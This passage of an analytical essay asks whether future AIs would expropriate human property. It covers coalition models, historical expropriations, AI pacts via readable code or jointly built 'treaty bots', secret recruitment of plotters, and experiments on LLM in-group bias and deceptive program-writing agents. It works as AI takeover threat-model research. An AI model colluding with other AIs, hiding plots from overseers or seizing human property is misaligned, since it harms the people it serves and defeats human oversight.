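However, a line may stop protecting the winners once nobody is left on the other side. Suppose that, in Fearon's model, 60 of 100 people exclude the other 40, who then leave the country. Any 31 of the remaining 60 can now nearly double their share by excluding the other 29. Fearon mentions that Africans who had united against European rule divided into ethnic coalitions after independence. Telugu speakers in the Indian state of Madras likewise divided by caste, region and religion once they had their own state. Fearon did not test how general this pattern is, and it mainly concerns competition for public money and jobs.

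In 1804, for example, Haiti's first independent ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French, and the state took their estates. The 1805 constitution barred white people, except some Germans and Poles, from owning land and classed all Haitians as black. Dessalines then began checking the titles of mixed-race landowners, many of whom claimed estates that had belonged to their French fathers. Army officers killed him in October 1806, and the country split in two.

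American and Tasmanian settlers still had other outsiders to rob, whereas Haiti had hardly any French people left. If that explains the difference, AIs that had taken everything from humans would be more like the Haitians, unless they could turn to unowned resources. A few cases can't establish this, but AIs in the majority would have some reason to worry about further takings.

### AIs that expect to become obsolete

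Assadi gives AIs a more specific reason to worry, which is that they could become obsolete. In the interview with Filan, he imagines three types of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing capability. They do all the useful work, and humans live on what they own. If the AIs took the humans' property, A would see that it might be next once it was obsolete too. Assadi compares the rule the takers would be setting to the slogan "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which is a bad rule for anyone who expects to stop working.

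The restraint condition can be used to calculate how much added risk would deter A. Suppose A owns 100 units, its share of the humans' property would be 20, and it discounts the future at 3.5 percent a year. If A will be obsolete in ten years, it should refuse to take part if doing so raises its chance of losing everything at that point by more than about 28 percentage points. If it has forty years left, the threshold is about 79 points. Rapid progress in AI would therefore strengthen this argument, because each type would expect to be obsolete sooner.

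Filan first objected that the AIs could keep everyone who is useful and cut out everyone who isn't. Assadi answers that AIs would become obsolete too, but it isn't clear that they must. Filan says engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve for that. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, and suggests that a digital emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, would have many of the same advantages as an AI. Filan doubts it, since copying a brain onto a computer doesn't change its design. If he is right, a rule against idleness would be little threat to an AI that can keep upgrading itself, though the AI would still have to be able to afford the upgrades and care about what it would become.

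Filan suggests that AI design could eventually reach a physical limit, after which the best AIs would never become obsolete. Assadi thinks this is a long way off, and that changes in society could still put AIs out of work. For example, an AI that is perfect at making one children's fad might be useless when the next one arrives. Filan accepts that AIs will probably keep improving for some time after they overtake humans.

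Expecting progress to end could undermine restraint long before it does. Suppose AI types A, B and C arrive in that order, and everyone knows that C will be the last and will have enough power to take what it likes. C has no successor to fear, so its own future gives it no reason to spare idle owners. B then expects to lose its property to C however it treats others, so it gains nothing by sparing A. A expects the same from B, so it has no reason to spare humans. Restraint can survive if no generation knows whether it is the last, and if later generations treat their predecessors as those predecessors treated idle owners. Pensions depend on a similar expectation, because workers who pay for today's retirees count on later workers to pay for their own retirement.

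Even an AI that will never be obsolete may have to fear the strike discussed earlier, because a small rise in the weaker AIs' pay could outweigh the gains from a taking. If the weaker AIs earn 40 units a year and demand 5 percent more, the stronger ones pay an extra 2 units every year. At 5 percent interest, that is equivalent to losing 40 units now, so a taking that brought in less than 40 units wouldn't be worth it.

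Filan suggested that the strong AIs might plan to seize the strikers' hardware. Assadi replies that the strikers might destroy their own computers first. Filan thinks valuable computers would be well guarded, and they leave the question open. Assadi's better reply is that the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive work, so stronger AIs that destroyed them would have to build new ones. But weaker AIs have a reason to strike only if they think they could be expropriated next, which depends on where they think the line is.

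### Who would feel threatened by each line

Humans would be human, idle and older than any AI, so a taking from them would fit at least three different rules.

| Whose property the majority takes | Who would feel threatened | Who would feel safe |
|---|---|---|
| Humans' | Enhanced humans, emulations, and AIs that depend on human owners or customers | Most AIs |
| Idle owners' | AIs that expect to outlive their usefulness | AIs that can always upgrade, and the last generation |
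| Older minds' | Every AI that expects a successor | The newest AIs, until something replaces them |

Suppose three types of AI, A, B and C, hold 25, 35 and 40 percent of the power, and a taking needs more than half. If the AIs believe that only humans are at risk, all three types can safely join. If A and B instead believe that idle owners are at risk, and so refuse to join, C can't act alone with its 40 percent.

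If obsolete AIs kept their property while humans lost theirs, other AIs would have good evidence that only humans were at risk. Nobody can make that comparison until some AIs have become obsolete while owning property. Before then, a taking from humans would make it harder for AIs to tell whether they too would lose their property once they became obsolete. The takers could promise that obsolete AIs would be safe, but later generations might not keep the promise.

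Yudkowsky and Soares think the AIs would see the line between humans and AIs as obvious. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often didn't respect that of people from other cultures. Filan notes that people who expect AIs to become far more capable than humans could worry that killing pigs sets a bad example, but few seem to. Assadi replies that animals don't respect such rules themselves, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression is that most of them still aren't vegetarian. If that impression is right, it weakens Assadi's reply, because it suggests that expecting a stronger successor isn't enough to make people careful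 about precedents.

The AIs might instead base the line on the ability to cooperate in some advanced way that humans can't follow. Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same police and courts protect both the seller and Amazon. Assadi's stronger point is that some useful AIs would probably lack this ability too, and would feel threatened along with the humans.

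The most powerful AIs might have their own reasons to draw the line between humans and AIs. *On the Salience of Ethnic Conflict* (Esteban and Ray, 2008) compares conflicts between rich and poor with conflicts between ethnic groups that each contain both. An ethnic group can combine the money of its rich members with the labour of its poor ones, while the poor on their own struggle to pay for a fight. In some cases the rich would prefer peace, but propose an ethnic alliance to keep the poor from uniting against them. Similarly, the newest AIs might offer older ones a share of the humans' property to keep them from siding with the humans. The analogy is loose, since Esteban and Ray assume that both ethnic groups have the same mix of rich and poor. Older AIs that understood the offer might also worry that, with the humans' property already taken, theirs would be next once they became obsolete.

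### What would blur the line

Grace suggests that humans would be safer among a vast range of different AIs and mixtures of human and AI. Caselli and Coleman's discussion of height helps to explain why. Few groups have used height alone to exclude people, because most people are close to the average, and any cut-off there would put many of them at risk of being misclassified. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the killers used height and other physical features to identify Tutsis, and also killed Hutus who looked like Tutsis. If minds ranged continuously from unaided humans to the most capable AIs, the minds near any cut-off would have reason to oppose it.

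But variety protects unaided humans only if the cut-off is uncertain, because they would be at the bottom of the range and the AIs might agree on a cut-off just above them. Variety among the AIs may therefore help more. If AIs differ from one another as clearly as they differ from humans, Grace's condition for a special case no longer holds, and AIs have to wonder which difference will decide who is expropriated next.

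Human enhancement would let some people cross the line. As with passing in Caselli and Coleman's model, this would protect the people who stayed behind only if enough others could afford to cross. If only a few could, the taking would still be profitable, and its likely victims would have lost some of their most capable allies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people modified enough to keep doing useful work in the far future would no longer be recognisably human, though Assadi isn't convinced. Deterrence depends more on whether the enhanced people would still feel threatened when others robbed ordinary humans.

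Organisations that include both humans and AIs could give AIs a direct stake in human property. Fearon argues that men and women don't form rival coalitions over public money because they live in households that share income. But sharing a household did not protect wives' property in England, where a woman's money and movable goods generally became her husband's when they married, until reforms in 1870 and 1882. Husbands had a reason to protect the household's wealth, but not their wives' control of it. An AI that managed a company for human shareholders might be in a similar position, and could gain if they lost their shares. But an AI that had lent money against those shares would lose its collateral, as Zimbabwe's banks did when the government seized the farms.

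If humans and AIs shared the same laws, the line between them would be less useful to anyone trying to expropriate others. Grace thinks it would be terrible to have different laws for humans and AIs from the start, or separate legal systems like those of foreign nations. Assadi similarly argues for giving AIs property rights, because AIs have an obvious reason to unite against humans if the law treats every AI as property and every human as a possible owner. He points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

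How well any of this works may depend on how quickly AIs overtake humans. Assadi expects a long period in which AIs are much better than people at some jobs and worse at others. That would leave time for many kinds of AI to appear, for mixed companies to form, and for AIs to build up property under the same law as humans. If a unified, extremely powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, few of those connections would exist, and Assadi thinks expropriation would be more likely.

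## Whether AI agents could bind themselves not to turn on one another

An AI that expects stronger AIs to rob it later has a reason not to help them rob humans now. A reliable promise from the stronger AIs not to rob it would remove that reason. Slippery-slope deterrence works in the 2008 coalition model only because the agents in it can't make such promises binding.

### What one reliable promise changes

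Without reliable promises, Agents 3, 4 and 5 leave one another alone and get 25, 33 and 42 percent of the prize. If two of them can sign an unbreakable pact not to turn on each other, they can eliminate the third. Both partners gain, and neither is at risk afterwards.

| Who signs the pact | Their shares afterwards | Who loses everything | How likely the pact must be to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 3 and 4 | 43% and 57% | Agent 5 | 58% |
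| Agents 3 and 5 | 37.5% and 62.5% | Agent 4 | 67% |
| Agents 4 and 5 | 44% and 56% | Agent 3 | 75% |

Agents 3 and 4 each do best by allying with the other, so they sign an agreement and eliminate the strongest agent. Agent 5 could offer Agent 3 half the prize to prevent this, and Agent 4 could respond with a better offer, much as in Usher's example of five people. But the bidding ends as soon as two of them have signed.

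The last column shows that the promise doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If Agent 4 might break its word and take everything, Agent 3's expected share is 43 percent of the prize multiplied by the chance that the pact holds. If that chance is above 58 percent, Agent 3 expects more than the 25 percent it has in peace.

The same calculation works for larger groups. Suppose the victims own a fraction $f$ of all property, the takers divide it in proportion to what they already own, and a taker loses everything if the pact fails. If everyone's property would otherwise have been safe, a taker gains only if the chance $q$ that the pact holds satisfies

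$$q > 1-f$$

If humans owned 1 percent of everything, AIs would need a pact more than 99 percent likely to hold before robbing humans was worthwhile. If humans still owned 90 percent, a pact slightly more than 10 percent likely to hold would be enough. Modest improvements in AIs' ability to commit to one another are therefore most dangerous to humans while humans own most of the world's property and AIs are already strong enough to take it.

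Commitment can also protect people. All three agents could sign a pact to leave one another alone, which is roughly how Grace describes law. But two agents who can sign their own pact gain more by excluding the third. Humans would have the best chance of being included if the AIs bound themselves early, while humans still had enough power to insist on inclusion.

### Copies, readable code and joint enforcers

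Partners who want exactly the same thing don't need promises from each other. A company can run many copies of one AI, and if all the copies want the same outcome for the world, none of them minds which copy holds the property. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call such copies "pieces of the same AI". If Agents 4 and 5 were such copies, they would act as a single agent with three quarters of the power and could eliminate Agent 3 without endangering each other.

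Even copies of the same AI have conflicting goals if each wants to enrich itself or if they work for competing clients.

AIs with different goals might make reliable promises by letting one another read their code. The idea comes from game theory, where Tennenholtz described it in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When people play the game once and can't make promises, both defect. But if both players submit the same program, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both programs cooperate. If one player switched to a different program, the other program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1 point.

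*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that readable programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. This is weak reassurance, because although such programs could sustain peace among Agents 3, 4 and 5, Agents 3 and 4 could also use them to guarantee each other's safety while they eliminate Agent 5. A program also binds an AI only in matters that the program controls, so if the AI can act outside it, the other side has to trust the AI as well.

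Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can already read simple programs of this sort fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The highest accuracy was 88 percent, which OpenAI's o4-mini reached after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names from the code. It was still 84 percent accurate when they scrambled all the names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

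An error rate of 12 percent would be low enough for Agent 3 to trust Agent 4, but much too high for AIs that wanted to rob a group with 1 percent of the wealth. Newer models can probably read code more accurately. But most of these programs weren't written to fool a reader, and AIs negotiating over property would have good reason to write deceptive ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and rewrite them after seeing the opponent's previous program. They told some copies only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The researchers then used the scores to simulate which type would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of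 honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers displaced both other types. Honest cooperation therefore didn't reliably emerge, even between only two players with complete access to each other's programs.

A third way to make a promise reliable is to build something that enforces it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could jointly oversee the construction of another AI that both trust. Suppose Agents 3 and 4 each give one unit of power to such an enforcer before eliminating Agent 5. Agent 3 then has a power of 2, Agent 4 has 3, and the enforcer has 2. The pact holds as long as the enforcer sides with whichever partner is attacked, because together they outweigh the attacker.

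Agents 3 and 4 could also build a common successor that pursues a combination of their goals, or merge into one mind. There would then be no partner left to betray. The resulting agent would have seven of the twelve units of power, enough to eliminate Agent 5. But each would have to make sure that the other wasn't cheating during the construction, which would be difficult.

### A settlement that leaves humans out

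Yudkowsky and Soares use these possibilities to support their claim that AIs could respect one another's property but not people's. They imagine two AIs agreeing that "this is mine, and that is yours", and that neither will touch the other's things without a mutually beneficial trade. If humans couldn't resist much, the AIs would not need to recognise them as the owners of most of the Earth.

People have to judge strangers by their past behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might not have to, because they could inspect one another's minds or redesign themselves to be easier to check. In the earlier example, an AI onlooker could find out directly whether the takers would rob anyone weak or only humans. If they would rob only humans, the taking would give the onlooker no reason to expect the same treatment.

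On this view, humans couldn't join these deals. A person helping to oversee the design of a new AI couldn't propose a trustworthy mind or recognise one designed to cheat. Humans would have to rely on someone else to inspect the design, and the AIs best able to do that might be the ones that stood to gain from the expropriation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare human ownership of a world full of much more capable AIs to a city that legally belongs to mice. The law requires the human residents to obey the mice, who make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They expect that the human residents would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could predict when or how.

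The prediction about the city is surely right, but humans, unlike mice, can understand a contract, object to a breach and hire a lawyer. The residents could also ignore the mice's claims without endangering their own houses, because nobody would infer anything about human owners from that. Assadi expects AIs to acquire property under laws that descend from human society, so an AI's title might depend on the same rules as a person's. The analogy works best if the AIs can replace those rules with a settlement they trust, but whether they can is in dispute.

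Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that such a settlement is certain, or even that there will be several AIs to make one, since they think a single AI might defeat its competitors first. Their argument holds if any one of these routes works, so the precedent effect offers protection only if all of them fail.

### Private information and hidden flaws

Assadi agrees that if AIs had no trouble coordinating, they would have no reason to keep property rights, whose function is to solve coordination problems. He also expects AIs to coordinate better than people do now, but he doubts that coordination problems would disappear.

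According to bargaining theory, even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal for two reasons. They may be unable to make binding promises, or they may have private information that they can't safely reveal. Suppose Agent 3 secretly has a weapon that makes it as strong as Agent 5. It could demand a larger share in return for its help, but Agent 4 might think it was bluffing. Agent 3 could prove its strength by showing how the weapon worked, but Agent 4 could then prepare a defence against it.

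Assadi also doubts that sharing code would help as much as people imagine. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which no programmer chose individually. He describes such networks as "opaque even to themselves" and closer to brains than to software with provable properties. Access to an agent's weights would be useful to another AI, but it wouldn't necessarily let that AI predict what the agent will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner make the same distinction, and their players exchanged short Python programs, not weights.

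He calls jointly built enforcers "treaty bots" and worries that one party could secretly build in a flaw. In the example above, if Agent 4 had hidden a way to control the enforcer, Agent 4 would have five of the seven units of power once Agent 5 was gone, and could eliminate Agent 3. A less sophisticated party might be unable to find such a flaw, or to contribute to the design at all.

That last problem could give humans some allies. The weaker and older AIs have the most to fear from expropriation, and they are also the least able to check a treaty bot. An AI that can't tell whether the bot is rigged should treat the offer of a treaty much as Agent 3 treats an unenforceable promise.

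Opacity seems a less lasting obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could redesign themselves to be legible. Whatever enforces an agreement also wouldn't have to be as complicated as the AIs bound by it. People who don't trust each other can use a bank account that needs two signatures, and simple software could similarly stop one AI from spending shared funds or switching on shared machines without the other's consent. But it would be harder to write simple software to recognise every way of breaking a promise not to attack.

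Assadi is probably right that some risk of betrayal would remain, but whether it would protect humans depends on its size. Suppose an AI already owns two hundred times what it would gain from expropriating humans. It should refuse to take part if doing so adds half a percentage point to its chance of losing everything. If the added risk would be 10 percentage points without a pact, a pact that removed 90 percent of it would leave one point, and the AI should still refuse. A pact that removed 99 percent would leave a tenth of a point, and the AI should take part. An imperfect pact could therefore leave enough risk to protect humans who own little compared with the AIs, provided the AIs feared betrayal to begin with.

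Failed bargains could also hurt humans. If AIs couldn't agree on how to divide human property, they might fight over it instead of leaving it alone.

### Recruiting a majority in secret

Somebody has to propose a pact before partners can keep it. Grace points out that people invited to join a plot risk punishment even for failing to report it, so they have good reason to expose the organiser. A larger plot is more likely to be discovered, and the rest of society will treat it as more serious.

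The organiser in the earlier example, who needed 51 recruits, had about a 36 percent chance of keeping the plan secret. If exposure is the only way to fail, a recruit should join only if the gain is at least 1.8 times the punishment. Few people would accept those odds for a share of Alaska worth $2,900.

The organiser's risk depends more on the number of independent decisions than on the number of AIs. Suppose that copies of three models hold most of the power, and that all copies of a model respond to an invitation in the same way. The organiser then takes three 2 percent risks instead of 51 and has a 94 percent chance of success, so the attempt is worthwhile if the gain is more than about 6 percent of the punishment. An organiser with a private copy of another AI could test the invitation on it first without risking exposure. Copies with different instructions and memories would sometimes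 respond differently, so the number of independent risks would lie somewhere between the number of models and the number of copies.

AIs may also be able to organise without private invitations. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident investigated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some 1,200 agents started independently, and about 700 of them organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had designed. They were a majority, but they were collaborating on a task, not asking one another to rob a fellow agent. The incident shows that large groups of AIs can form quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a member would report a plot.

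If AIs could read one another's minds, conspirators could trust each other more easily, but their plot would also be harder to hide. If inspections were routine, AIs that wanted to uphold the law could detect the conspirators, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. Conspirators would benefit only if they could inspect each other while preventing everyone else from inspecting them.

### How current models treat humans

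Experiments with today's models can show whether the models favour AIs over humans and how readily they divide into groups. These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether the fear of being expropriated next would restrain AI agents, because the agents tested have no lasting property to lose.

The best-known result comes from *AI–AI bias*, in which Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other language models to choose between pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. A person had written one description in each pair and a language model the other. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever came first. Human assistants also chose, without knowing who had written what. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written text.

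| | GPT-4's text: chosen by models | GPT-4's text: chosen by humans | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text: chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough. In *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accept that the models may have been reacting to a characteristic AI style rather than to the writer's identity. They argue that the harm to humans would be the same, since style is poor evidence of a product's quality. But a human seller who had an AI write the advertisement would get the same advantage, so the bias doesn't separate human owners from AI owners. It could still move trade away from people who write their own advertisements, without any pact or vote among AIs.

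Models seem to treat people better when told who is human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini divide points between members of two groups by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 7, the middle one, gave both recipients 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the other. When the other group also consisted of AIs, the agents' average choice was 4.2, which strongly favoured their own side. When the other group was described as human, the average was 6.7, close to an even split. The same thing happened in two other versions with different trade-offs.

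*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested influence instead of generosity. Twelve models answered questions with one correct answer after seeing the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AIs, and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as humans. The difference between the human label and no label could be due to chance. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most effects of group membership disappeared.

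So the models gave some extra weight to AIs but showed little sign of hostility to humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have made them defer to people. If so, the results are reassuring about models trained this way, but they can't show how AIs with different training would treat human owners. The models also gave up nothing by being fair, since Wang and colleagues' agents kept none of the points they were dividing.

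### How current models treat one another

AIs would be harder to unite if they also divided among themselves. Del Giudice and colleagues put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games where they had to elect a leader or vote to remove one another. Removing an agent took about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained by supporting its own family.

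When the agents could see which family each belonged to, they formed factions by family. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions mostly followed the false labels, and arbitrary colours had a similar effect. Without labels, no such factions formed. The divisions also made agreement harder. Across the two games, groups with visible labels succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for groups without them. In removal games with 12 agents, groups with labels succeeded only 61 percent as often as groups without them.

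These are fairly small open-weight models, and none of the games included humans. But the results fit Grace's hope that divisions among AIs could compete with the division between AIs and humans. They also show a danger, because a meaningless label like "teal" was enough to create a faction, and "human" is a much more meaningful label.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) studied 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*, played by 49 AI models. Seven players talked in private and voted one another out over five rounds, and the eliminated players then chose the winner from the two who remained. When the finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support one from their own company. The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no clear preference. The players had anonymous names, so voters may have been responding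 to a familiar style. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, about three times what chance would give, so its rivals evidently didn't unite to remove the strongest player in time. Murphy warns that agents may behave differently when the stakes are higher.

Favouritism also depends on what agents have seen others do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models into small societies with two arbitrary groups. The agents shared points for ten rounds and then made separate test decisions. When agents lost nothing by giving points away, a group label alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism out of 10 in the models that responded most. When agents could keep the points for themselves, this fell to about 2.

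History mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, watching the ten rounds increased favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label. When Chen replaced the real history with one where everybody shared equally, favouritism nearly vanished. When the history showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent favoured the other side too.

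This resembles one half of the precedent effect. An AI that copies its group might be more willing to join a second taking after seeing a first, which would give the others a reason to fear the first. But if the first taking were from humans, the AIs might learn to take only from humans. Three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points almost equally regardless of the labels or the real history, though Astra did respond strongly when Chen gave it an artificial history of groups favouring their own members.

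### Dividing resources by vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the three-person division in the first section. Three copies of GPT-4.1 each represented a group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group got a fallback payoff. In twelve games the groups' interests conflicted, and Ali ran each of these in two versions under each voting rule.

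Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 plans passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two plans passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the potential victim, but mostly by preventing any agreement.

The representatives often missed deals that would have helped all three. In 60 further games that required unanimity, played by the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative at risk always asked for a plan that benefited everyone. In one game the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42, and the second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first proposed 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. Plans that benefited everyone passed in only 6 of the 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

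These agents were told to maximise their own group's payoff, so the experiment can't show whether AIs would choose to exploit a minority without that instruction. Each game also ended after one final vote, so the winners had no reason to fear being expropriated later. A better test of slippery-slope deterrence would let the same agents keep their winnings and vote again, with binding pacts available in only some of the games. If the deterrence works on AIs, they should take from the third party less often when they can't bind themselves not to take from one another afterwards.

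## What AIs would gain and lose by taking human property, all at once or by degrees

Even AIs that trusted one another completely would have to decide whether human property was worth taking. In the restraint condition, that depends on how much of the world's wealth humans still owned ($W$) and how much taking it would waste ($c$).

### How much there would be to take

Two examples with invented numbers show how much difference the human share of wealth makes. In both, the world's wealth is 1,000 units, 100 equally rich AIs own everything that humans don't, and all the AIs would divide what they took equally. Both also assume that the taking itself costs nothing and that the AIs don't discount future losses.

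| | Illustration 1: humans own 1% | Illustration 2: humans own 60% |
|---|---|---|
| What each AI owns | 9.9 units | 4 units |
| What each AI would gain | 0.1 units | 6 units |
| Smallest $p$ that deters, if an AI could spend its loot before anyone robbed it | 1% | none |
| Smallest $p$ that deters, if a later taking would cost it the loot too | 1% | 60% |

In the first illustration, an AI would risk 9.9 units to gain a tenth of a unit, so a very small danger is enough to stop it. In the second, it would risk 4 units to gain 6. If it could spend the 6 first, it would take them even if it were certain to lose everything else later.

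Even an AI that saw no danger in taking human property would refuse in the first illustration if doing so lowered the value of its own property by slightly more than 1 percent. In the second, the costs would have to add up to 600 units, as much as the whole prize.

People who own only a small share of the economy needn't be poor. If the economy grew to a thousand times its current size, one percent of it would be ten times everything people own now.

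AIs would be most tempted to take human property early on, because humans now own practically all the land, power stations, computers and AI companies. If AIs began with 1 percent of all wealth, and theirs grew by 20 percent a year while humans' grew by 10 percent, the human share would take about 48 years to fall to 60 percent and another 57 to fall to 1 percent. AIs might be strong enough to take human property long before humans' share of wealth became small.

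Forecasts of how much wealth humans will keep differ widely. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to leave the descendants of today's most patient AI investors owning almost everything, assuming the heirs can hold on to it. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, compares humans to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and much of the growth went to new companies that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. AIs would also keep some of the value they created, which they could reinvest, because owners of capital wouldn't know exactly how much they could charge for its use.

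One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. If so, they resemble the humans in the first illustration, who live comfortably with a small share of the total. AIs would be less tempted to take human property under the gloomier forecast, in which humans keep only a small share, than under Trammell and Patel's. Trammell and Patel's forecast is also dangerous because if a few heirs owned nearly everything, most humans would have little to lose and might side with the AIs.

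AIs might also put the property to better use than its human owners do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that this would create economic pressure to move land, energy and raw materials away from human uses. But AIs could also afford to pay more for the property. If a plot is worth 20 units to its human owner and 100 to an AI, they might agree on a price of 60, and taking the plot instead of buying it would then save the AI 60 units. If the owner won't sell at any price, as people may refuse to sell the fields that feed them, the temptation is stronger because the AI would gain the full 100 by taking the plot.

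*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that a conflict over energy, land or minerals could end with AIs seizing all physical capital, but its survey of policies assumes that this doesn't happen.

### Separating human property from everyone else's

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson recommends letting uploads, or emulated people, live and work among ordinary humans and use the same institutions to lend and sell. He concedes that everyone else could always agree to turn against a small group, and that we could do it to retirees today. Shared institutions would make this harder, because the takers would first have to separate the victims' property from their own.

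An index fund might hold shares for human and AI savers together. Anyone taking only the humans' shares would have to find out who ultimately owned each account, including those held by trusts, pension funds and companies owned by other companies. Debts would be even harder to deal with, because AIs that owed money to humans would gain if the debts disappeared, but AIs that had lent to humans would lose their collateral, as Zimbabwe's banks did. A court that stopped recognising human owners would also have to decide whether an AI that had bought land from a human still owned it.

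*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) lists the effects of unclear ownership: buyers pay less for land with a doubtful title or leave it unused, nobody maintains it properly, and owners can't borrow against it. Even a small loss of value from such doubts would be enough to protect the humans in the first illustration. If AIs had bought a third of their property from humans, and doubts about those purchases lowered its value by 3 percent, they would lose 9.9 units, almost exactly what they stood to take. In the second illustration, the AIs would gain more than they lost even if all their own property became worthless.

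To deter expropriation, its costs must also fall on the takers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. The merchants' creditors couldn't recover their loans, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with anyone in Portugal. The Inquisition carried on anyway because it kept the assets while other people bore most of the cost.

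There is some evidence that shared investments can change how people vote. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They had a financial stake in peace even if they never employed or worked for a Palestinian. Idle human owners might have a similar tie to AIs.

But separating AI holdings from human ones may be easier than it sounds. The takers could pass a law confirming every AI's title, much as the buyers of monastic land kept their estates. Good records would also help. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents so that the law can hold someone liable for what they do, proposes a special kind of company for AIs, with human owners. If most human wealth consisted of shares in such companies, AIs could remove the human shareholders from the register and leave every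 factory, contract and loan as it was.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he defends his suggestion that ordinary humans might become this world's retirees. Ems might be reluctant to expropriate or kill them if both groups relied on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems still had social ties to humans. Ems would also retire. According to Hanson's summary for MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, an em that stays in work has a useful career of perhaps a subjective century and must then retire to a slower speed.

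Ems typically run a thousand times faster than humans. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, replied on Econlib that this speed makes even a small risk alarming. He calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk in one human year is about 40 percent.

His figure requires about a hundred em generations per human year. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, each generation would last about ten subjective years.

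| Length of an em generation | Generations in one human year | Chance of expropriation in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% |

Caplan also assumes that every generation independently runs the same risk. There might instead be a 95 percent chance that the arrangement is completely stable and a 5 percent chance that it is fragile, with a 10 percent chance of ending in each generation. The first generation's risk would still be 0.5 percent, but the risk over a hundred generations would be only 5 percent. Hanson replied more modestly that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which isn't the same as telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two.

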